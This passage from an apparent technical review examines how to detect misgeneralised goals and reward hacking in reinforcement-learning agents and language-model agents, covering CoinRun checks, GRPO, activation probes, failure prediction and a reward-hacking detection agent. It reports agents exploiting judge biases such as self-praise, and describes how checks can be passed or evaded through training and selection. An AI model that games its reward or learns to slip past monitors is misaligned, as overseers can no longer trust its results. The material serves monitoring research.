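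The theorem states that if α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and loses more than βC there. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Consider a policy that always pursues the proxy and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that is bad for the true goal.
2. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.
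3. Since α is no larger than ε, this policy is good enough for training to stop.
4. After deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels, which averages more than βC.

For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the policy's average training return can be within 0.01 of the best. If 90% of levels after deployment are distinguishing and C is 0.8, the policy loses more than 0.72. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the agent to learn.

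Monitoring that relies on averages has the same problem. If the agent's predictions are right in the other 99% of training levels, an error of 1 in each distinguishing level adds only 0.01 to the average error in predicted return. A monitor is more likely to detect the fault if it also reports the worst individual levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different kind of training, based on regret, which is the gap between the agent's return in a level and the best possible return there. The agent trains on levels that an adversary chooses for their high regret. Ideally, the resulting policy has small regret in every level, and therefore small average regret in any mixture of levels. The proof assumes that the adversary can choose distinguishing levels and that the reward in them is correct. If the reward were wrong, the same method would only teach the agent to pursue it more reliably.

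The researchers tested this in three maze games:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in one corner of the maze. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish. Ordinary training already succeeded with 1%.
- In a version of Keys and Chests, ordinary training again needed about 10%. One regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

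The method failed in Keys and Chests because it estimated regret by comparing the agent's latest return in a level with the highest return achieved there during training. Agents rarely got a high return by chance when chests were scarce, so the method couldn't measure how much return they were missing. When the researchers instead calculated the best possible return with a separate program, the same method worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level. Here, as with the Frogger agent that avoided the river, the agent's own record was a poor guide to what it had failed to learn.

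### CoinRun, check by check

We now apply all the checks to the CoinRun agent, reasoning from the definitions rather than running an experiment. The coin is somewhere in the middle of the level, and the agent has run past it to the end wall. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, show an agent in this position jumping against the wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind the agent. The level ends after 1,000 steps.

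If the critic gives every position at the wall a value of 10, the reward for the coin, and γ is 0.999, each step at the wall has a TD error of only −0.01. Langosco and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training, so the logged values would be on a different scale.

If the value fluctuates independently by about 1 point from step to step, ordinary TD errors will be about 1.4 points in size, and an alarm for single steps has no chance of detecting −0.01. But most of the fluctuations cancel in the discounted sum, since only the first and last values remain. After 500 steps at the wall, the sum is

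0.999⁵⁰⁰ × 10 − 10 ≈ −3.9

The fluctuations in the two remaining values add only about 1.2 points of uncertainty, so a running sum could reveal the problem within a few hundred steps.

The time limit may produce a much larger signal. If the log records it as the end of the episode, the final state has value 0 and the last TD error is −10. This error doesn't appear if the log records the run as interrupted and keeps the last value at 10.

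| Check | Situation in this level | Would it raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations | The coin is in a place it never occupied in training | Possibly, as soon as the coin comes into view |
| Single TD errors | The error is −0.01 per step | No, except perhaps at the time limit |
| Sum of TD errors | The sum reaches −3.9 after 500 steps | Probably, long after the agent has passed the coin |
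| Model with value | The agent has no model, but a developer could train one | Not if the model has also learned that the wall brings a reward |
| Bi-predictability | Moving right no longer changes the agent's position | Possibly, after some time at the wall |
| Value with reward | No move brings a reward, and all moves lead to similar values | No, unless the coin is one move away |
| Action with value | Pushing against the wall loses almost no value | No, but it would if the agent could pass through the wall |
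| Successive plans | The agent keeps trying to go right | No |
| Sub-goal with intended goal | The positions at the wall have the highest value | Yes, if the list names the coin; no, if it names the end of the level |
| Same level with the coin moved | The agent gets the coin at the wall but not elsewhere | Yes, if the tester counts a missed coin as a failure |

The agent makes its mistake when it passes the coin, but no check based on values or rewards is likely to flag it. The critic's value estimate hardly depends on whether a coin is visible, so the TD error stays close to zero at that point.

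If the agent's value in the middle of the level is 6 and it touches the coin there by accident, the TD error is 10 − 6 = +4. An alarm for large errors would be more likely to go off then than while the agent is stuck at the wall.

Someone who has seen only the training levels might well list "reach the end of the level" as the goal, and the agent's mistake would then pass the sub-goal check.

### Other gaps

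Testing may never reach the situations where the agent goes wrong. If the fault appears in 1% of levels, a test of 100 randomly chosen levels has a 37% chance of missing it. With 300 levels, the chance falls to 5%. If the fault never appears in the test environment, testing more levels of the same kind won't reveal it.

The actor and critic can also share an error. They learn from the same runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. Comparing several separately trained agents may not reveal the error either, because Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals when they repeated training with different random starting points.

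In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Both "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" would have earned full reward in training, so a person has to say which one was intended because the training data doesn't show it.

An agent can also cause harm that its sensors don't detect. If a delivery robot has no sensor that registers scratches, its logged observations will be the same whether or not it scratches the floor. Prediction errors can reveal a hidden feature if it later affects something the agent observes, as in Frogger, where cars entered the road from beyond the high-vision agent's view. If the scratches never affect the robot's observations or rewards, only an outside inspection can find them.

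Finally, a developer may train the agent to pass the check. Suppose we add a penalty for disagreement between the CoinRun agent's actor and critic, and train it on levels with a permeable end wall but the coin still beside it. The actor could learn to stop at the wall, or the critic could learn to assign high value to moving right. Either change would remove the disagreement without requiring the agent to pursue the coin. Similarly, Fujimoto and colleagues found that the method that directly minimised Bellman error often produced the least accurate values.

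Repeatedly selecting agents that pass a check can have the same effect, even without a penalty. If a check misses 10% of faulty agents, and a developer trains 20 faulty agents independently, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. If the developer kept that agent, the check would appear to have worked. Shihab and colleagues also list agents that learn to evade detectors as a danger in real use, but they didn't test this. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some checks out of both training and selection.

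### Adding the missing information

Internal checks are still useful despite these limits, because they can find software bugs, faulty sensors and poorly trained values without anybody specifying the right goal. They also need little computation, and Shihab and colleagues report a computing overhead of only about 4% for their detectors. But a clean result is only weak evidence that the agent has the intended goal, so a developer also needs evidence from outside the agent's records.

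Varied test levels provide some of this evidence by separating the intended goal from its substitutes. The tester must think of the right variation, or use an adversary that can find it, and needs a reward or another measure of success that remains correct in that variation. A written list of goals needs less computation, but the designer must describe the goals well enough to cover situations that didn't occur in training.

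A person can also judge specific outcomes that a program has selected. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins and no rewards. Their algorithm then produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without a person's choice, got it in 65.4%.

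One human answer was enough here because the algorithm had already found the correct alternative. The answer wouldn't have helped if both pictures had shown a wrong goal. The evidence also comes from a single game. The company that owns the algorithm ran the test and hasn't made the method public.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, ask for human judgement before the agent acts. Their program learns how the environment works, invents possible behaviours, and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It then learns a reward function from the labels. To choose informative examples, it looks for four kinds of behaviour:

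- behaviour on which several learned reward functions disagree
- behaviour that the learned reward function rates very highly, in case the rating is wrong
- behaviour that it rates very poorly, to learn what is unsafe
- behaviour unlike any that the person has already labelled

The highly rated examples test directly for reward hacking. If the program has learned to reward a useless loop, that loop will tend to appear among these examples, and the person can mark it as worthless before any agent acts on it. In a navigation task, the method learned to recognise every unsafe state and the resulting agent never entered one, while agents trained with the older methods failed 75% of the time.

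The invented examples can include states that no test run has visited, but they have to be realistic enough for a person to understand. An adjustable setting controls the balance between realism and informativeness. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users whose answers came from the correct reward function, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people make mistakes.

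## Can language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning be checked this way?

A language-model agent reads an instruction and a record of everything that has happened so far, often writes some reasoning, and then writes an action, such as a search, a click or a command. The environment's reply is added to the record before the next step. Reinforcement learning can train such an agent, but the training may leave out some of the quantities that consistency checks compare.

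### Training without a critic

PPO trains a critic alongside the actor. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) describes PPO as the dominant method for training language models on human feedback until recently. The critic is typically as large as the language model, and *PVPO* (2025) gives the extra memory and computation it needs as the reason for dropping it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same question:

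1. Sample a group of answers from the model.
2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a coding agent attempts a task four times, and two attempts pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The formula in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the same advantage. A mistaken step in the middle of a successful attempt therefore also gets an advantage of 1.

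GRPO's group average is a rough estimate of the value at the start of the task, so a run's reward minus this average corresponds to the undiscounted sum of the run's TD errors. GRPO therefore keeps the sum but not the individual errors, which would show where in the run the surprises occurred. The sum can't reveal a general bias either, because the differences from the average within a group always average zero.

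Some language-model training still uses a critic. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for noughts and crosses, where games vary in length, but not for a simpler task with a fixed number of steps. But *Group Policy Gradient* extends critic-free training to reinforcement learning in general, so the value checks may become unavailable for other agents too.

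### Which comparisons still work

The Frogger agents kept meeting the same few hundred situations, but a language-model agent rarely meets the same situation twice because its record grows with every step. An average for each situation would therefore usually rest on a single case. The reward also often arrives only at the end. The table shows how these differences affect each comparison when there is no critic.

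| Comparison | Status | Reason or substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Value with immediate reward | Lost | Every reward before the last step is zero, and situations don't recur |
| Value with what happens next | Needs a substitute | A probe estimates the chance of success from the model's activations at each step |
| Learned model with value | Lost | There is usually neither a critic nor a separate model of the environment |
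| Running total with its usual level | Needs a substitute | Tokens used so far, compared with other runs of the same task |
| Predicted with actual observations | Needs a substitute | The agent writes down what it expects a command to return, or a probe predicts it |
| Bi-predictability | Lost in practice | Long texts have too many possible values for reliable entropy estimates |
| Action with value | Needs a substitute | A probe estimates the value of each available action |
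| Action with plan | Survives | The written reasoning often contains a plan |
| Successive plans | Survives | Somebody must decide when two differently worded plans are the same |
| Equivalent situations | Survives | The check needs only a reworded task and a rule for comparing results |
| Sub-goal with intended goal | Needs a substitute | A person compares the goal stated in the reasoning with the intended one |

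Even with a good probe, the original sub-goal check would work badly, because almost every state would have only one recorded successor. If the estimated chance of success went from 0.4 to 0.6, then to 0.5, then to 0.7, the check would mark the state at 0.6 as a sub-goal, although the estimate may have dropped to 0.5 just because the agent ran a test that failed.

Predicting observations looks more promising. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict the outcome of a coding agent's edits up to 25 steps ahead. A monitor could compare these predictions with what actually happened.

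### Comparing written reasoning with action

Schmied and colleagues tested whether a model acts on its own correct reasoning. They used a multi-armed bandit task, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between buttons that give random rewards with unknown averages. A standard algorithm, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far and picks the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons that have been tried less often.

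The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a language model from Google, to write out this algorithm, calculate the totals and then act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 steps and identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When the calculation was correct, it chose the button it had just identified 21% of the time, and the best button among those it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

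This disagreement is visible in the text without a critic. It also has a recognisable cause, which is that the model tended not to try new buttons. When Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 27B try every button at the start, it almost matched the UCB algorithm.

A monitor also has to distinguish actions the model chose from actions the surrounding software inserted. In these experiments, a program extracted the action from the model's text and substituted a random action if it found no valid one. Unless the log marked these substitutions, some would look like contradictions between the model's reasoning and its actions.

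Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. After they trained the two smaller Gemma2 models, both tried more of the buttons and lost less reward. But the 87% and 21% figures come from the largest model, which they didn't train, so those figures don't show how often a trained agent contradicts its reasoning.

A model's choices can also contradict its own predictions. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a language model estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes in a simulated coding task with 46 states. When a planning algorithm used these estimates to choose the moves, the task took 29.94 minutes, the same as with the true probabilities. When the model chose the moves itself, the task took 32.96 minutes, or 32.21 if it reasoned first.

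Without reasoning, the model's own choices matched those based on the true probabilities in only 54% of states, but raised the cost by only 10%. With reasoning, they matched in 59% of states and raised the cost by 8%. Many of the disagreements must therefore have added little to the cost or occurred in states the agent rarely reached. This is a reason to measure the value lost as well as the rate of agreement. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the simulated task and made the choices, so the result may not apply to real programming.

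### Why agreement between words and action is weak evidence

A value estimate is a prediction that can be checked against what happens. If a critic gives an agent a 90% chance of success and the agent succeeds in only half of its runs, the critic is wrong. A language-model agent produces both its written reasoning and the action that follows, but the result of the action doesn't show whether the stated reason was the real one.

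The model writes its action after its reasoning, with the reasoning as part of its input. The reasoning may have led to the action, or the model may have written a plausible justification for an action it would have taken anyway, and the text could be identical in both cases. A better test than reading the text is to edit the reasoning and see whether the action changes, as Bush and colleagues altered the plans they decoded from a Sokoban agent.

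GRPO doesn't train the model to give accurate reasons either. If two attempts in the same group pass the tests, every token in both gets the same positive advantage, even if one attempt's explanation is accurate and the other's is irrelevant. A critic, by contrast, is trained to reduce the difference between its estimates and the returns.

Vague reasoning is also compatible with many actions. If a shopping agent writes "this product fits the request", a reader could find that consistent with clicking on almost any product. A specific statement, such as a calculation that identifies one button, is compatible with far fewer actions.

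A clear contradiction is therefore more informative than agreement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and says that developers need auditing techniques beyond examining written reasoning.

### Reading values from activations

Researchers can use probes to compare actions with values when there is no critic. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in two environments. In Grid, an agent had to reach a goal on a five-by-five map while seeing only the adjacent squares. In WebShop, it had to find and buy a product that matched a request.

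The researchers trained linear probes to predict which actions were better. For Grid, they calculated the remaining distance to the goal after each move, based on the part of the map the agent had seen. For WebShop, they ran the agent 40 times after each possible product click and averaged the rewards. They then compared the probe's preferred action with the model's.

| Environment and model | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
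|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

When the models chose a worse action, probes could often identify the better one from the models' activations. In Grid, the probes worked even where the agent had to move away from the goal to get round an obstacle, so they weren't just measuring the straight-line route.

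But a model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can extract from it. When Luo and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction the probe had learned, the effects on the models' choices were small and inconsistent. They had more success with a direction based on how activations naturally change when one action becomes better than another. They used the probe to decide when to push the activations in this second direction, which raised Qwen2.5-32B's average WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

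Using a probe also changes the kind of check this is, because somebody has to supply the right answers, whereas a critic learns its values during the agent's own training. In Grid, the answers came from the known location of the goal, which is an external expectation. In WebShop, they came from the reward, so a mistake in the reward would affect them too. Luo and colleagues prompted existing models without training them on either task, so the mismatch may be smaller in an agent trained with reinforcement learning to do these tasks well.

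### Predicting failure during a run

A probe can also estimate the chance that the whole run will fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such probes to stop runs early if they seemed likely to fail. They tested three small language models in WebShop and TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes. Each of the first six rounds had its own probe, and a run was stopped if the estimated risk of failure after that round was above a threshold.

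The method set its thresholds from successful runs, as in conformal prediction, but added a margin for the uncertainty of having few runs. When the target was to let 90% of successful runs finish, it saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and the environment. A stricter target needs more data. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of successful runs would finish takes 299 successful runs, even if the monitor stops none of them.

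The probes could have saved tokens just by recognising hard tasks, so these savings don't show that they detected problems in particular runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference in difficulty with an agent that solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten.

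Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk. Its AUROC is 0.90, which means a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen success 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either task, every attempt gets the same risk, so the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance.

The same thing happened in large collections of runs. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only the failure rate for each combination of task and model had an AUROC of 0.945 overall but 0.50, which is chance level, within tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested linear probes on the activations of two coding models after one to ten turns. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The length of the text so far predicted failure better than the probes overall but was also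 almost useless within tasks.

These probes mostly predicted the value of the starting state. A probe that detects only the task's difficulty gives roughly the same estimate throughout a run, so its estimated TD errors stay near zero until the end, however badly the run is going.

In runs that lasted at least ten turns, predictors based on visible behaviour improved from a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict in weaker models. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This suggests that more capable agents may be harder to monitor, although the models differed in other ways too.

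Stopping runs early would also require much better predictions. In simulations with recorded runs, early stopping helped an agent solve more tasks within a fixed token budget only when the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

Ruan and colleagues used smaller models and different tasks, so these results don't refute theirs. Their data include four or eight runs of each task, so they could measure the AUROC within tasks directly. *Divergent Paths* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing an unfinished run with labelled runs of the same task. GRPO already produces groups of labelled runs during training, but a user with a new task wouldn't have any.

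All these predictors learn what counts as success from the recorded outcomes, so even a perfect one would assign a low risk to runs that exploit a mistake in the reward.

### Detecting reward hacking in training logs

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with an environment called CHERRL. In rubric-based training, a language model acts as a judge and scores answers against written criteria. CHERRL gives the judge a known weakness by adding 0.5 to the ordinary score if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout.

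The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on instruction-following tasks and health questions. They tried each of the four features on both datasets. Reward hacking emerged in six of the eight training runs, and the researchers defined when it began as follows:

1. At each training step, measure the average gap between the score with the bonus and the ordinary score.
2. Measure the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature.
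3. Smooth both measurements over five steps.
4. Find the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. Repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%.
5. Take the most frequent of the 12 results as the onset, and the earliest and latest as a range.

Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of answers received it. The rule doesn't require the ordinary score to fall, so the onset marks when the shortcut became common, which may be before it did any harm. The onsets ranged from step 68 to 478. The model found a shortcut sooner if, early in training, answers containing the feature tended to be good.

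The detectors had access to neither the ordinary score nor the bonus. The researchers' detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language-model agent that can search the logs, count patterns and run calculations. It compares answers from early and late in training, looks for a possible shortcut, and narrows down when it appeared. The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with monitors that read the model's written reasoning and final answers.

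| Detector | Runs missed, out of six | Average error in runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA, two versions | 0 | 20 and 28 steps |
| Claude Code, four versions | 0 | 33 to 70 steps |
| Reasoning monitor | 3 | 72 steps |
| Reasoning monitor that also saw the score | 3 | 100 steps |

Most of the total error for the better version of RHDA came from one run, where the shortcut spread gradually. It placed the onset at step 383 instead of 301, which was still within the range of 301 to 443.

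The reasoning monitors' poor results don't show that the written reasoning lacked evidence. The monitors saw only three examples from each of 16 training steps, judged each step separately, and used about 0.1 million tokens per run, compared with RHDA's 1.7 million. A monitor that could compare reasoning from different stages of training would provide a fairer test.

The experiment also doesn't show how early in training any detector would have flagged the change. All of them examined complete logs, so they could work out what had changed using answers from long after the onset, which a detector running at step 100 wouldn't have.

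The comparison included only runs with reward hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the detectors raise false alarms. The researchers also had two runs in which the model never exploited the bonus and two with no bonus. Testing the detectors on these four would be a useful first step.

RHDA sometimes identified when a fault began but misidentified the fault itself. In the health run where the model learned to praise itself, one version of RHDA placed the onset within one step of the reference but described the shortcut as a formatting template. A developer who trusted that description might have changed how the judge treated formatting and left the reward for self-praise in place.
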